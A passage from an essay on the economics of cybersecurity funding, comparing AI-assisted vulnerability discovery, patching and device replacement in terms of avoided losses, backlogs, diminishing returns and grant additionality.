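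The device estimate is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If unsupported equipment causes the whole difference in claims rather than half, replacing it avoids $288 million in losses and narrowly beats patching. But insurers can see only which firms attackers hit, not whether an attacker who skipped one firm broke into another. If criminals move on to the next exposed firewall, replacing one protects its owner but barely reduces total losses. This displacement affects the software options too. If attackers replaced half of their lost attacks under every option, only patching would still avoid more in losses than the funder spends.

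Before choosing a bug-finding program, a funder should ask how many of the program's last hundred findings the maintainers fixed, and how many organizations would suffer if an attacker used a typical flaw in the software it checks.

### Search and repair need each other

The example treats the three options as alternatives, but search and repair are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue. In that model, faster discovery isn't enough once useful reports arrive faster than an organization can deal with them.

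Finding flaws without fixing them can even increase risk. In the original scenario, maintainers leave about 69,000 of the new findings unpatched. Someone could steal or leak the reports describing them, and a long queue can hide an urgent flaw among minor ones. If just one in 2,900 of these reports revealed to attackers a flaw they would otherwise have missed, the damage would cancel out the $113 million benefit.

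There is no evidence so far of leaks on that scale. When Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws, Mosk found no increase in the number exploited, but those firms had mostly fixed the flaws before publishing them. Careful triage, as in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, also limits the danger by keeping false alarms out of the queue.

More repair doesn't always improve security either. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, the slower of discovery and patching limits security. In the paper's numerical example, patching speeds up so much that discovery becomes the slower of the two, and attacks then grow without limit. A funder therefore has to keep checking which one is slower.

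The budget example has a similar turning point, which comes when defenders have fixed the roughly 35,000 unpatched findings they start with, at a cost of $176 million. After that, more spending on repair achieves nothing unless defenders also search for new flaws. Finding and fixing a new flaw costs $6,279 and returns $1.91 per dollar, which is less than clearing the backlog returns but more than replacing devices does. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to clear the backlog first and then pay for search and repair together.

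### Diminishing returns

The first million dollars spent searching for flaws usually buys more protection than the hundredth million, because a search that starts with the most exposed code later has to move on to code that attackers can barely reach. Better models can hide this decline for a while by lowering the cost of finding each flaw, as happened with the Linux kernel.

Repairs may get harder faster if AI fixes the well-understood flaws first, because, as *After Cheap Discovery* points out, the remaining queue will contain more flaws that cut across a whole system. Cheaper patch-writing does little to reduce the cost of the expensive work, which is judging what a change might break, adapting it to older versions, scheduling a release and getting customers to upgrade. The $5,000 in the example might be reasonable for the first 20,000 repairs and much too low for the next 20,000.

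Device replacement also has diminishing returns, because a sensible program replaces internet-facing equipment first. An old router deep inside a network may not be worth $5,000 to replace.

### Spending that would have happened anyway

A grant buys nothing new if it pays for work that the recipient would have done without it. To allow for this, a funder can multiply the expected benefit by the share of the work that would not have happened otherwise. If a software company would have run 80 percent of its AI scans with its own money, a scan program that seems to avoid $5 in losses per dollar avoids only $1.

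This discount is probably large for Project Glasswing's launch partners, which are among the richest companies in the world and have strong reasons to find flaws in their own products. Anthropic's credits mainly gave them a model they couldn't buy at the time. Now that several companies sell comparable models to approved defenders, free credits for such firms would add much less. However, the credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because running a model costs its developer less than the list price.

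Insurance already pushes some companies to spend more on security. In a 2024 survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 76 percent of companies had increased this spending so they could apply for a policy. But only about 10 percent of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, so most of them aren't under that pressure.

Public money is therefore more likely to fund repairs that would not have happened otherwise if it goes to small utilities, town governments and volunteer projects rather than large technology companies. Each repair at these smaller organizations is more expensive, because the grant has to pay for people as well as tools. In the budget example, a company would have done two thirds of its $5,000 repairs anyway, so each repair the grant adds costs $15,000. A repair at a volunteer project could cost that much and be equally good value if it would not have happened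 without the grant.
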